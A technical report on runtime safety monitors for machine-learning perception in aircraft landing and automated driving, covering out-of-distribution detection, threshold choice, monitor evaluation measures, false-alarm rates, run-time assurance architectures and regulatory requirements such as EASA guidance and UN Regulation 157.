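A network's raw confidence score does not satisfy EXP-04 unless the developers calibrate it. Of 1,000 held-out detections with scores near 0.9, about 900 should be correct. If only 700 are, the system should report 70% confidence for such detections. Calibration in clear daylight is weak evidence of calibration in fog, so an assessor should ask which conditions the calibration data cover.

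Distances need a similar conversion, because a *D*² of 8.0 means nothing to a pilot. *Enhancing Safety in AI-Based Object Detection* (Chen and Wang, 2025), a master's thesis with Volvo, found that an object detector's performance tended to fall as inputs got farther from its training features. The evidence so far comes only from a driving simulator, but if this held on real roads, developers could convert distance into expected accuracy.

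### Setting a threshold without knowing the threat

All these scores need a threshold except the box monitor, whose limits come directly from the training data. The threshold is usually set to accept a fixed share of familiar inputs, such as 95% or 99%, in the hope that it will reject most dangerous ones. This requires no examples of unfamiliar inputs, but the familiar inputs used to set the threshold have to match those in operation.

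A single threshold can also produce different false-alarm rates for different kinds of input. Lee and colleagues aimed for a 5% false-alarm rate on driving images and found that the actual rate ranged from zero to 36.6%, depending on the size of the box and whether it touched the edge of the image. When they compared each box only with others of similar size and position, the range narrowed to between 2.6% and 5.8%. The runway detector would have the same problem, because the runway is tiny at three nautical miles and fills much of the image near touchdown. Its developers should set separate thresholds for different distances.

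Developers can also tune the threshold on examples of known threats. In *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) tested whether this helps against a threat that the developers did not foresee. They used 24 monitors and nine threats, including new objects, blur and deliberate attacks. For each threat, they tuned the threshold in four ways: on ordinary images alone, with examples of that threat added, with examples of the other eight threats added, and with examples of all nine added.

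In the same experiment, the researchers first chose the threshold with the best F1 score, which combines precision (the share of rejected answers that were wrong) and recall (the share of wrong answers rejected). In 116 of 864 runs, the resulting monitor rejected everything. Such a monitor can have a high F1 score. If 80% of the answers in the tuning set are wrong, rejecting every answer gives a precision of 80%, a recall of 100% and an F1 score of 0.89. The researchers also tried alternatives, including the g-mean, which is the square root of the product of recall and the share of correct answers accepted. The g-mean is zero for a monitor that rejects everything.

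A system trained to detect known threats may fail to detect new ones. Li and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise keyboards, porcupines and "other", with cups and skyscrapers as the examples of "other". It correctly classified bottles and cans as "other" but failed to do so for hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than cups.

*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) instead starts by setting the largest perception error that the controller can handle, then uses an unfamiliarity detector to predict when the error will exceed that limit. This gives the threshold a physical meaning. The developers still need examples of large errors to check the predictions. The paper also cites a proof that, in several settings, no method can be guaranteed to learn a good unfamiliarity detector from a finite amount of data.

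### Is unfamiliarity a good stand-in for error?

Guérin and colleagues argue that a safety monitor should reject wrong answers, and that detecting unfamiliar inputs is a poor substitute. If *f*(*x*) is the model's answer and Ω(*x*) the correct one, the model scope is

*D_f* = {*x* : *f*(*x*) = Ω(*x*)},

and a perfect monitor rejects exactly the inputs outside it. Unlike "unfamiliar", this definition is unambiguous, and developers can apply it to any labelled test set.

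Suppose a model makes 50 errors on 1,000 familiar images and 400 on 1,000 unfamiliar ones. A perfect detector of unfamiliar images would reject all the unfamiliar ones. It would catch 400 of the 450 errors, miss the 50 on familiar images, and discard 600 correct answers.

The researchers carried out this calculation for all 54 combinations of 27 image collections and two types of network. They simulated a perfect detector by using the known source of each image. Even with new kinds of object, which suit such a detector best, it missed more than 7% of the model's errors in most combinations. It did worse on changes in appearance and on deliberate attacks. Six real monitors also ranked differently depending on whether the researchers scored them on detecting unfamiliar images or on detecting errors, so a developer who relied on the usual benchmarks could choose the wrong monitor.

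*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey from largely the same group, notes that switching to the error-based view only requires new labels for the test data. Labeling is harder when a model outputs a quantity, such as a steering angle, because the output is always slightly wrong and somebody has to decide how large an error counts as a failure.

One argument for using both error detection and unfamiliarity detection is that they catch different problems. *Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning* (2023) tested both on two simulated robot tasks, nut assembly and threading, and the combination performed better than either alone. The unfamiliarity detector caught broadly strange situations, while the failure detector caught small deviations at critical moments. Dario and colleagues recommend the same combination for a different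 reason. A monitor that relies on the network's internal signals may fail when a corrupted image disrupts the network, so they recommend checking the image first.

Another reply is that developers can measure how well a monitor detects errors only on the errors they have collected. In new conditions they cannot tell whether the monitor would detect a wrong answer, so discarding some correct answers is a reasonable precaution, as it is when an aircraft leaves its ODD.

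Li and colleagues argue that most of these methods measure unusual features or uncertain labels rather than unfamiliarity itself. A classifier for cats and dogs may confidently call an aeroplane a dog if the aeroplane has the features that separate dogs from cats. This strengthens the case for judging monitors by the errors they catch. Guérin and colleagues are right to evaluate monitors that way, but their results do not justify removing a simple check on the input.

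### Benchmark results from 2025 and 2026

Benchmarks usually report the AUROC and the FPR95, which is the share of unfamiliar inputs that a monitor accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones. Lee and colleagues compared methods for detecting unknown objects on an object detector trained on either everyday photographs (PASCAL-VOC) or driving images (BDD100K). The unknown objects in these results came from MS-COCO, another image collection. VOS retrains the detector with artificial outliers, SAFE trains a small extra network, and PLUM is Lee and colleagues' own method.

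| Method | FPR95, everyday photographs | AUROC, everyday photographs | FPR95, driving | AUROC, driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 72% | 0.83 | 81% | 0.76 |
| Energy | 57% | 0.84 | 60% | 0.77 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 97% | 0.58 | 57% | 0.88 |
| Nearest neighbour | 60% | 0.85 | 43% | 0.90 |
| VOS | 46% | 0.90 | 46% | 0.87 |
| SAFE | 51% | 0.79 | 24% | 0.92 |
| PLUM | 44% | 0.91 | 24% | 0.95 |

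PLUM also uses a Mahalanobis distance, so its lead over the plain version comes from other differences. It takes features from an earlier layer, before the network discards information that does not help it recognize the known classes, and it compares each box only with similar boxes. On everyday photographs, these two changes together raised the average AUROC from 0.59 to 0.93. PLUM still accepted about a quarter of the unknown objects in the driving test and nearly half in the other test.

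Some of this success may reflect differences in image style rather than the objects, because the familiar and unfamiliar images come from different collections. When Lee and colleagues applied PLUM to patches of background with no detected object, the AUROC should have been 0.5. It was within 0.06 of that in most tests but reached 0.735 in one. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) identifies two further flaws in the benchmark. Some of the "unfamiliar" images contain known objects, and neither measure penalises a detector for completely overlooking an unknown object.

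In image classification, results depend heavily on the choice of test images. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) draws its unfamiliar images from within the validation set of ImageNet, a standard image collection, so detection methods should get less help from differences in style. None of the 21 methods tested achieved an FPR95 below 64.4% with any model. One model that averaged 21.2% on other test sets scored 65.0% on this one. Mahalanobis-type distances were the best or close to the best for every model. The paper also reports that removing mislabelled images from 11 older test sets lowered the average FPR95 from 22.6% to 12.2%, so some apparent failures had been labelling errors in the tests.

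Results on sequences of data are no more reassuring. In *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn by trial and error, the best method raised an alarm on 37.8% of normal readings when its threshold was set to catch 95% of abnormal ones. The abbreviation for this rate is similar to the one for the earlier measure, but the two rates can differ widely for the same monitor, so anyone comparing monitors should check which definition a paper uses.

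### The regress problem

A learned monitor of inputs or outputs needs its own ODD, as does a learned check on operating conditions. For this reason, Christensen and colleagues left neural detectors out of their method for learning an ODD. Such detectors would also need separate training and assurance. A second such monitor could check the first, but it would need its own ODD too.

Developers can avoid some of the regress by using simpler monitors. Setting brightness limits takes data but no neural network, and engineers can test the limits like ordinary software. A Mahalanobis monitor is only partly simple, because its formula is fixed but its features come from the network it is meant to check. Conformal ranking guarantees a limit on the rate of false alarms for familiar inputs, however opaque the score, but it doesn't guarantee that the monitor will detect unfamiliar ones.

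The most practical answer is to test the monitor and the model together rather than treat the monitor as a separate source of safety. If the model fails on one image in 1,000 and the monitor misses one failure in ten, undetected failures occur on one image in 10,000. To show that the monitor misses fewer than 10% of failures, developers need about 30 independent failures, and the monitor must catch them all. At one failure per 1,000 images, collecting them takes about 30,000 tests. By the 3/*n* rule, testing the pair directly for an undetected failure rate below 1 in 10,000 also takes about 30,000 tests, so the monitor makes the system safer without reducing the testing needed to prove it.

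Testing on artificially blurred or noisy images would produce 30 failures much faster. It would show how well the monitor catches failures caused by blur and noise, but these may be very different from the failures that occur in service.

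## Measuring what monitors catch and what they cost

For every image, the model is either right or wrong, and the monitor either accepts or rejects its answer. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, introduced three measures that cover these outcomes:

| | Monitor rejects | Monitor accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Model wrong | Safety gain | Residual hazard |
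| Model right | Availability cost | Useful answer |

In the simplest version, each measure is a share of all the images. Suppose a model errs on 200 of 1,000 images, and the monitor rejects 80 of those errors along with 100 correct answers. The safety gain is 8%, the residual hazard 12% and the availability cost 10%. The safety gain and residual hazard always add up to the model's error rate.

The general version scores the whole system instead of single images. Safety gain is the average improvement in a safety score when engineers add the monitor. Residual hazard is the gap in that score that remains between the monitored system and one whose model is never wrong. Availability cost is the average loss in a score for completing the mission. Evaluators have to define both scores, including, for example, whether missing a pedestrian on the pavement matters as much as missing one on the road.

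A monitor that rejects images at random is a useful baseline. If it rejects 18% of images, it catches about 18% of the errors, and the error rate among accepted images stays the same. The monitor in the example also rejects 18% of images but catches 40% of the errors, which lowers the error rate among accepted images from 20% to 14.6%.

### The runway experiment

Dario and colleagues used these measures to test three monitors on a runway detector. They further trained YOLOv5-n, a small pretrained network, on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and used 1,458 images of five other runways for validation. The test set had 2,212 synthetic images of 79 new runways, each showing one runway. A predicted box counted as correct if its overlap with the true box was at least 70% of the area the two covered together, a stricter threshold than the usual 50%. An image counted as an error if the detector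 missed the runway or produced any wrong box.

The monitors worked in series. The ODD monitor checked the limits of the landing cone, the OOD monitor checked four simple image properties, and the OMS monitor checked the network's internal signals after it had run. The last three columns of the table are calculated from the published figures in the first three.

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Images rejected | Errors caught | Error rate among accepted images |
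|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 20.5% | 23% | 19.6% |
| OOD | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.1% | 20% | 19.9% |
| OMS | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 10.6% | 20% | 18.1% |
| ODD + OOD | 7.4% | 12.7% | 27.5% | 34.9% | 37% | 19.5% |
| ODD + OMS | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 27.7% | 37% | 17.6% |
| OOD + OMS | 7.1% | 13.1% | 20.2% | 27.3% | 35% | 18.0% |
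| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 40.8% | 48% | 17.7% |

(The 20.2% does not quite fit the detector's reported recall of 78.1%. With one runway per image, that recall implies errors on at least 21.9% of images. Dario and colleagues do not explain the difference.)

Together the monitors caught about half of the errors, but they rejected 41% of the images. Rejecting the same number at random would have caught 41% of the errors on average. The error rate among the accepted images was 17.7%, only slightly lower than the 20.2% for all images.

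Only the OMS monitor clearly beat random rejection on its own, catching 20% of the errors while rejecting 10.6% of the images. The ODD monitor beat random rejection by only a little over two percentage points and the OOD monitor by about one, differences that could easily be due to chance in a test of this size. Adding the OOD monitor to the other two rejected another 13.1% of the images. The detector was wrong on 17.6% of these, the same error rate as among the images that the other two had accepted, so the OOD monitor did no better than chance on clean images.

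The combined result shows that the three monitors do not simply duplicate each other. Dario and colleagues make the stronger claim that the monitors complement each other, because the combined safety gain nearly matches the sum of the separate gains. But three monitors that caught errors at random and independently, at the same rates, would together catch 1 − 0.77 × 0.80 × 0.80, or about 51% of the errors, slightly more than the 48% observed.

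The measured loss of availability somewhat overstates the ODD monitor's shortcomings, because it includes correct answers from outside the landing cone, where the designers never committed to making the detector work. Inside the cone, however, the other two monitors still rejected about 26% of the images to catch a third of the errors. Dario and colleagues conclude that availability is too low for safety-critical use. The detector is also far from ready, since it errs on one image in five.

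### Results on corrupted images

Dario and colleagues then corrupted the test images in five ways, at three levels of severity. The ODD monitor cannot detect such changes, so they tested only the OOD and OMS monitors. The table shows the two working together:

| Corruption | Model wrong | Images rejected | Errors caught | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, large | 81.6% | 100% | 100% | None accepted |
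| Noise, medium | 60.0% | 100% | 100% | None accepted |
| Brightness, small | 28.1% | 84% | 88% | 20% |
| Fog, medium | 26.1% | 81% | 81% | 27% |
| Frosted blur, medium | 38.6% | 33% | 29% | 41% |

With medium or large noise, the residual hazard was zero because the monitors rejected every image, including, at medium severity, the 40% that the detector had got right. Dario and colleagues consider such rejection rates acceptable because these corruptions are rare. This is reasonable for heavy noise, which suggests a faulty camera, and for fog, which is outside the ODD. That reasoning does not justify the OOD monitor's 15% availability cost on clean images.

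The monitors did worst on medium frosted blur, where they missed 71% of the errors. They did slightly worse than rejecting images at random, so an accepted image was more likely to be wrong than one chosen without a monitor.

The OMS monitor alone also did badly under medium noise, catching 6% of the errors and rejecting 37% of the correct answers, probably because the detector often drew no box for the monitor to check.

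### Why AUROC does not settle the question

AUROC summarises a monitor's performance over all possible thresholds, but a monitor in service uses only one. Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, tested a monitor that reads the internal signals of a laser-based object detector over four successive frames. Its AUROC was 0.704, compared with 0.686 for a single-frame version. The detector had missed at least one road user in 15.25% of the 6,019 test frames. At the default threshold, the four-frame monitor caught 66% of those frames, compared with 74% for the single-frame version, but it also raised fewer false alarms. AUROC alone therefore cannot show which version would make a car safer.

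Dang and colleagues point out that a high AUROC suggests a good threshold exists but does not ensure that developers can find it. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) proposes a measure that also penalises poor separation between the scores of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Separation matters because, when the scores lie close together, a small mistake in the threshold can change the result completely.

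A score also depends on what the test counts as bad. The runway monitor of Valentin and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.96, but the bad images were crops with all four runway corners outside the frame. The test therefore shows that the monitor can tell whether a runway is in view, but not whether it notices a corner that is several pixels off. According to the paper, errors of more than two pixels can shift the calculated position by hundreds of metres.

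### From images to accidents

Even the three safety measures can mislead if evaluators calculate them image by image. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues simulated a car that had to brake for a pedestrian stepping out between parked cars. Their monitor checked image contrast and whether boxes appeared too suddenly, and any alarm stopped the car for the rest of the run. They ran the scenario 53 times with different image faults.

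| How they judged the monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector errors in single images | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor caught three quarters of the errors on individual images with few false alarms. But it prevented only about four out of eight accidents and reduced availability by 80%. Each run had 220 frames, so even a low rate of false alarms per frame was likely to stop the car at some point.

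In another test, a monitor checked possible emergency landing sites for a drone. It removed about 80% of the hazard when the researchers scored each site separately, but only about a third when they scored the site the drone chose. Rejecting a safe site can be dangerous if the only alternative is to open a parachute over a road.

*The missing link* (2021), which develops a safety case for automated driving, calls for an explicit formula linking errors in single frames to the sequences of errors that cause a hazard. For example, one misplaced bounding box may be harmless, but several in a row can make the system misjudge an oncoming car's speed and lead to an unsafe left turn.

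### False alarms per hour

The share of alarms that are true depends on how rare the problem is. If a share *π* of inputs is outside the ODD, and the monitor detects a share *D* of these and raises false alarms on a share *F* of the rest, then

share of alarms that are true = *πD* / (*πD* + (1 − *π*)*F*).

Suppose 1 input in 1,000 is outside the ODD, and the monitor detects 95% of those inputs but also raises a false alarm on 1% of the inputs inside the ODD. About 9% of its alarms would then be true (0.00095 / (0.00095 + 0.00999)). A camera that takes ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour, which would lead to about 34 true alarms and 360 false ones. The true alarms may all come from a single 3.6-second episode, in which case the crew would get one real warning an hour among hundreds of false ones.

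Stefan Axelsson described this problem in computer intrusion detection in 2000, and *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that researchers in the field still underestimated it. The problem is easy to miss when failures are much more common in the test set than in operation. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) tested a detector of AI agent failures on a set in which 87% of the runs had failed, and at least 97% of the detector's alarms were correct. With the same detection and false-alarm rates, only 25% of alarms would be correct if 5% of runs failed, and 6% if 1% did.

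A monitor that checks ten images a second can wrongly reject only about 1 image in 360,000 if it is to raise no more than one false alarm in ten hours. The best single monitor in the runway experiment wrongly rejected 6.6% of images, which at ten images a second is nearly 2,400 an hour.

### Requiring several alarms in a row

A common remedy is to act only after several consecutive alarms. *Progress-Based Fault Detection and Health-Aware Task Allocation for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) notes that if false alarms are independent, requiring *K* in a row cuts their rate from *F* to roughly *F*ᴷ but adds at least *K* − 1 samples of delay. With *F* = 1% and *K* = 3, the 360 false alarms an hour would fall to about one every 28 hours.

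However, successive images are not independent, because whatever caused a false alarm, such as an unusual field beside the runway, is usually still in view a tenth of a second later. Suppose each false alarm has an 80% chance of being followed by another on the next image. The 360 false alarms then come in about 72 runs, averaging five images each, and 64% of the runs reach three images. Requiring three alarms in a row would therefore still give the crew about 46 false warnings an hour. Requiring ten in a row would reduce that to about ten an hour but delay every true warning by 0.9 seconds.

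Hospital alarms show the same pattern. *Classification of Methods to Reduce Clinical Alarm Signals for Remote Patient Monitoring* (2023) cites an intensive-care study in which a 14-second alarm delay cut false alarms by 50% and a 19-second delay cut them by 67%. If readings taken every second had been independent of each other, these delays would have removed nearly all the false alarms.

Correlation can also make a monitor raise fewer alarms than its designers intended. In one configuration in *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (2023), the average time to a false alarm was about 32 times the target. A detector that raises alarms this rarely may also miss real changes without anyone noticing.

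Satellite navigation sets exact limits on false alerts, so the error from treating correlated samples as one is easier to see. Dunik and Orejas (2024), in *Advanced Receiver Autonomous Integrity Monitoring*, consider a false-alert probability limit of 4 in a million per 15 seconds. If the 15 one-second samples were independent, this would allow 0.27 in a million per sample. For noise that persists for about 100 seconds, they calculate that it allows about 1.3 in a million per sample. The usual shortcut treats the whole 15 seconds as one sample and allows 4 in a million, which is about three times too high.

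Designers can avoid the independence formula by measuring the false-alarm rate directly. *Simulation and Real-World Evaluation of Attack Detection Schemes* (2018) does this with long simulations at many thresholds, then selects the threshold that gives the desired rate. The time available for a response should limit the number of alarms required. *Hardware faults that matter* (2022) uses a critical reaction time of 0.5 seconds, or 15 frames at 30 frames a second, and counts a fault as persistent if it appears in at least 10 of them. This rule tolerates a few missed frames, unlike one that requires an unbroken run.

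### Choosing a threshold from costs

Let *M* be the extra cost of missing a hazard, compared with switching to the fallback in time, and *N* the cost of a needless fallback. If the monitor can estimate the probability *p* that the current answer is dangerous, it should raise an alarm when *pM* > (1 − *p*)*N*, or

*p* > *N* / (*M* + *N*).

The threshold is about 9% if a missed hazard is ten times as costly as a needless fallback, and about 0.1% if it is 1,000 times as costly. Most monitors give only an uncalibrated score, so developers have to compare the total cost at several thresholds instead. The next table compares these totals for the four-frame monitor that Yatbaz and colleagues tested. The error counts come from their results, but the costs are invented, with *N* = 1.

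| Bad frames caught | Missed per 1,000 frames | False alarms per 1,000 frames | Cost if *M* = 5 | Cost if *M* = 10 | Cost if *M* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (no monitor) | 153 | 0 | 763 | 1,525 | 15,250 |
| 50% | 76 | 203 | 584 | 965 | 7,828 |
| 80% | 31 | 425 | **578** | 730 | 3,475 |
| 90% | 15 | 544 | 620 | **697** | 2,069 |
| 95% | 8 | 643 | 681 | 720 | 1,406 |
| 100% (every frame rejected) | 0 | 848 | 848 | 848 | **848** |

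At *M* = 100, the best option is to reject every frame, which means not using the detector. The monitor separates good and bad frames too poorly for any threshold to do better when a miss is weighted so heavily. The best threshold also depends on how often the model fails in service, so an evaluation on a test set full of difficult images will favour a monitor that is too sensitive.

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* recommends setting the threshold by how many alerts staff can handle. This is sensible when people review the alerts afterwards, but a crew's workload cannot justify missing a hazard during a landing. If no threshold keeps both the number of alarms and the risk acceptable, the developers need a better monitor or a better model.

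The approach in aviation is to fix the acceptable risk first and then try to keep the system available. *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (Beyer Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues, 2026) applies this to a camera that calculates an aircraft's position from points on the runway. The "protection level" is a bound on the position error that holds with a specified probability even if one of the points is wrong and the error is undetected. If the bound is below the largest tolerable error, the crew can use the camera. Otherwise, the system marks it as unavailable. A bound that is too cautious makes the camera unavailable more often than necessary. The calculation also needs a list of possible faults with their probabilities, because an unrestricted fault could shift the calculated position by any amount and be undetectable from the measurements.

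A monitor's performance also depends on the data used to set its threshold. Dang and colleagues got the best results when they tuned the threshold on examples of the same threat they later tested. Without such examples, tuning on ordinary images alone worked at least as well as adding a mixture of other threats, provided they tuned for a balance between errors caught and correct answers accepted. Their tuned thresholds also gave a better balance than the common practice of accepting 95% of correct answers. Developers should therefore use the hazard analysis to choose a few specific threats to tune for, and expect worse performance against any they did not foresee.

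### Verifying the monitor

A monitor needs requirements of its own. *Run-Time Monitors Design for Adaptive Radar Systems* (2023) recommends that designers specify what the monitor should verify, which inputs and outputs it reads, how often a limit may be broken and with what confidence, and which data it stores for later analysis. For a runway monitor, one requirement might be "no more than one false alarm in ten flying hours, with 95% confidence". By the 3/*n* rule, about 30 flying hours without a false alarm would show this. The hours should come from many different flights and airports.

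Developers should use separate data sets to build the monitor, set its threshold and run the final test. All images of the same runway should go in one set, as in Dario and colleagues' split between training and validation data, because near-copies in different sets would make the test too easy.

Missed detections are harder to measure because real failures are rare, so testers can inject faults of a known size. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* (2021) added random noise to the true positions of objects to measure false alarms, and a constant offset to measure detection. The checks against sensor data raised no false alarms with noise of up to about 0.3 m. They caught more than 90% of 0.4 m offsets when they divided the road into 0.2 m squares, but with 0.5 m squares the smallest error they could detect reliably was 0.7 m. The checks on each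 object's movement could not detect a constant offset, because an object that is always 0.7 m out of place still moves plausibly. A single average would hide which sizes and types of error a monitor cannot catch.

Developers can get a statistical guarantee if they have recordings of real faults. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* uses conformal calibration to limit the probability of missing a fault over a whole run, not just in one frame. The guarantee weakens if faults in service differ from those in the recordings.

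Finally, testers need to run the complete system with and without the monitor. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* describes simulations that replay the same scenarios both ways, so that testers can count the accidents the monitor prevented and its unnecessary interventions. They should also look for accidents that happen only with the monitor, as could occur when a drone rejects a safe landing site. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues stress that these results apply only to the model and ODD tested. Developers who retrain the model therefore have to test the monitor again, even if they have not changed its code.

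## Responding to an alarm

An alarm makes a system safer only if the response to it is better than continuing normal operation. Engineers therefore have to design a response for every alarm and show that it works in the conditions that trigger the alarm. The options below are listed from mildest to strongest.

| Response | Example | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Discard one output | Ignore the runway box from one blurred image | The fault is brief and the system can estimate the missing value |
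| Rely on another sensor | Use satellite positioning instead of the camera | The other sensor is accurate enough and works in the same conditions |
| Restrict speed or function | Slow down in haze, or stop changing lanes | The component still works, but with less margin |
| Warn a person | Tell a driver who is watching the road that the sun is dazzling the cameras | The person is already in charge and can act in time |
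| Hand over control | Ask a driver who has been reading to take the wheel | A fit person is present and has time to take over |
| Switch to a simpler verified controller | Fly a pre-programmed climb away from the runway | No person can act in time, and the simple controller can handle the situation |
| Stop safely | Pull onto the hard shoulder and park | Nothing can continue the task, and there is a safe place to stop |

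The mild responses work only for a limited time. The runway system can ignore one image because inertial instruments can estimate the aircraft's position until the next one. But if the measured acceleration is off by 0.05 m/s², the position error after *t* seconds is ½ × 0.05 × *t*², which is 2.5 cm after one second, 2.5 m after ten and 22.5 m after thirty. If a landing can tolerate 2.5 m of extra error, the system can discard images for ten seconds before it needs a stronger response.

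A second sensor helps only if it keeps working in conditions where the first fails. Fog that blocks a camera's view also degrades a laser scanner, but radar works through it much better. Slowing down is effective on the road because braking distance grows with the square of speed. Braking at 3 m/s², a car needs 150 m to stop from 30 m/s (108 km/h) but only 37.5 m from 15 m/s. An aircraft near its minimum flying speed can't slow down in this way, and it can't stop in the air. In the DLR's air-taxi scenario, the aircraft responds to people on the landing site by aborting the landing and, for example, flying to another site.

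Warning a person and handing over control are easy to confuse. A warning gives information to somebody who is already driving, whereas in a handover the system has to keep driving until the person takes over, even if it leaves its ODD before then. Every response that depends on a person should therefore have a deadline and a next step, such as pulling over if the driver has not taken the wheel within ten seconds.

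### Run-time assurance

In the 1990s, Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed Simplex, a way of switching between controllers. Aviation engineers call the general approach run-time assurance, and the standard ASTM F3269-21 describes an architecture for it. A complex function, such as a neural network, normally controls the aircraft. A safety monitor compares its behaviour with preset thresholds, and if the behaviour crosses one, a switch gives control to a simpler recovery function.

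At each check, a cautious monitor would take these steps:

1. Measure the current state, such as position and speed.
2. Work out the worst state that the complex function could bring about before the next check.
3. Leave the complex function in control if the recovery function could still keep the system safe from that state. Otherwise, switch now.

Suppose a car is travelling at 30 m/s towards a stationary lorry. The recovery function starts braking half a second after the monitor switches to it and slows the car at 3 m/s², so the car needs 15 + 150 = 165 m to stop. The monitor checks ten times a second, and in the worst case the complex function accelerates at 2 m/s² between checks. By the next check, the car would have travelled 3 m and reached 30.2 m/s, and it would then need about 167 m to stop. The monitor therefore has to switch when the lorry is about 170 m away, because if it waited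 until 165 m, it could switch one check too late.

This design is attractive because the complex function can do anything within its physical limits without causing a collision. Engineers concentrate their proof on the monitor, the switch and the recovery function. Torens and colleagues describe the design as an alternative route to certification for functions that nobody can prove safe before use.

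The proof holds only if the recovery function works from every state in which the switch might occur, including states outside the ML component's ODD. The recovery function also needs working sensors, power and computing after the complex function has failed, so switching does not help if both controllers use the same dirty camera.

The monitor must also be able to measure the state, which in the lorry example includes the distance to the lorry. If a neural network supplies that distance and fails to detect the lorry, the monitor will calculate that the road is clear and will not prevent the crash. Most published applications of the standard concern control functions, where position and speed are measurable. For this reason, Torens and colleagues extend the architecture with ODD and OOD monitors on the inputs.

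They also describe two research systems that steer an aircraft along the centreline while it taxis. In TaxiNet, the monitor combines computer vision with position and inertial sensors to detect large deviations from the line. The other system sets fixed limits on properties such as time of day, image blur and dirt. When performance declines, it switches to a different neural network or a traditional controller. A second network may keep the aircraft moving in more conditions, but it provides the assurance that Simplex relies on only if engineers have verified it, and they were trying to avoid the difficulty of verifying a neural network.

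### EASA's guidance on the remaining risk

Section C.5 of EASA's concept paper, "AI safety risk mitigation", covers this kind of protection. It addresses cases where an applicant may be unable to fully explain a model or fully meet the objectives for its development. Under Objective SRM-01, the applicant decides whether the remaining risk calls for an additional layer of protection, taking experience in service into account. The need is greater if the component has a critical function or a higher level of automation.

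Objective SRM-02 calls for putting the protection in place. EASA suggests monitoring the ML component's output, disabling the AI-based system when necessary and recovering through a traditional backup. It also suggests letting users switch the function off, where relevant, so that wrong outputs do not distract them. The applicant should evaluate these measures in the safety assessment, which may lead to requirements that the measures be independent of the ML component.

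EASA allows this protection to compensate for gaps in explainability and in the development process, but not for gaps in the safety assessment, information security or ethics-based assessment. An applicant who adds a backup must therefore still analyze how the system might fail. This restriction is sensible because only that analysis can show whether the backup would work.

EASA has separate objectives for helping the person who receives the alarm. The system should diagnose the failure and present the relevant information (HF-31), propose a solution (HF-32) and help the user carry it out (HF-33). EASA expects visual or auditory alerts that fit the rest of the cockpit and follow its existing rules on red warnings. In its notes for HF-31, EASA asks for details of what went wrong, why, and how it affected the output. A pilot close to the ground has no time to read all that, so the alert should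 show the required action first and the diagnosis later.

### The time budget

If a vehicle travels at speed *v*, the distance it needs between the start of a problem and a complete stop is

*d* = *v* × (*t*ₘ + *t*ₕ) + *v*²/(2*a*),

where *t*ₘ is the time the monitor takes to raise the alarm, *t*ₕ the time allowed for a handover and *a* the braking rate. For a car at 30 m/s that brakes at 3 m/s²:

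| Response | Time | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Brake at once | 10 s | 150 m |
| Wait 10 seconds for the driver, then brake | 20 s | 450 m |
| Take 1 second to confirm the alarm, wait 10 seconds, then brake | 21 s | 480 m |

If the car's sensors detect a fog bank 200 m ahead at motorway speed, the car will reach it in under seven seconds, before the ten-second handover is over. The car could travel at no more than about 57 km/h to fit both the handover and the braking into 200 m. At motorway speed, the system therefore has to use a map, a forecast or reports from other vehicles to predict when it will leave the ODD, because its sensors would detect the exit too late.

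A component can leave its ODD without warning, for example when a dust cloud appears. It then has to keep working outside the ODD until the response is complete, so engineers need to test it there as well. If a component fails abruptly just past a limit, as the second runway detector does in the bank-angle example, a safe handover would not be possible.

The time an aircraft's crew has to respond to an alarm during landing depends on the aircraft's height. At 70 m/s on a 3° approach, the aircraft descends about 37 m in ten seconds. If the crew needs ten seconds to take over and must begin climbing away from the runway no lower than 60 m, the alarm has to come by about 97 m, and an alarm at 70 m would be too late even if it were correct.

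Allowing ten seconds for a takeover assumes that the driver can respond in that time. A driver who has been watching the road may need much less time and one who has fallen asleep may need more, so developers should measure takeover times with drivers in the state that the system permits.

### What the vehicle rules require

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive a car on motorways while a driver remains available. Its original 2021 version requires the car to issue a takeover request when it can no longer continue. For a planned event, such as the end of the permitted road, the request must come early enough for the car to stop before the event if the driver does not respond. For an unplanned event, it must come when the system detects the problem. If the driver does not respond, the car begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre", but no sooner than ten seconds after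 the request unless there is a severe failure. During the manoeuvre, the car should normally brake at no more than 4 m/s².

Speed strongly affects this budget. The first version of Regulation 157 allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h, at which waiting ten seconds and then braking at 4 m/s² takes about 200 m. An amendment later raised the limit to 130 km/h, at which the same sequence takes about 525 m. Further changes to the regulation were on the agenda for June 2026, according to the Council of the European Union, so developers need to check the latest text.

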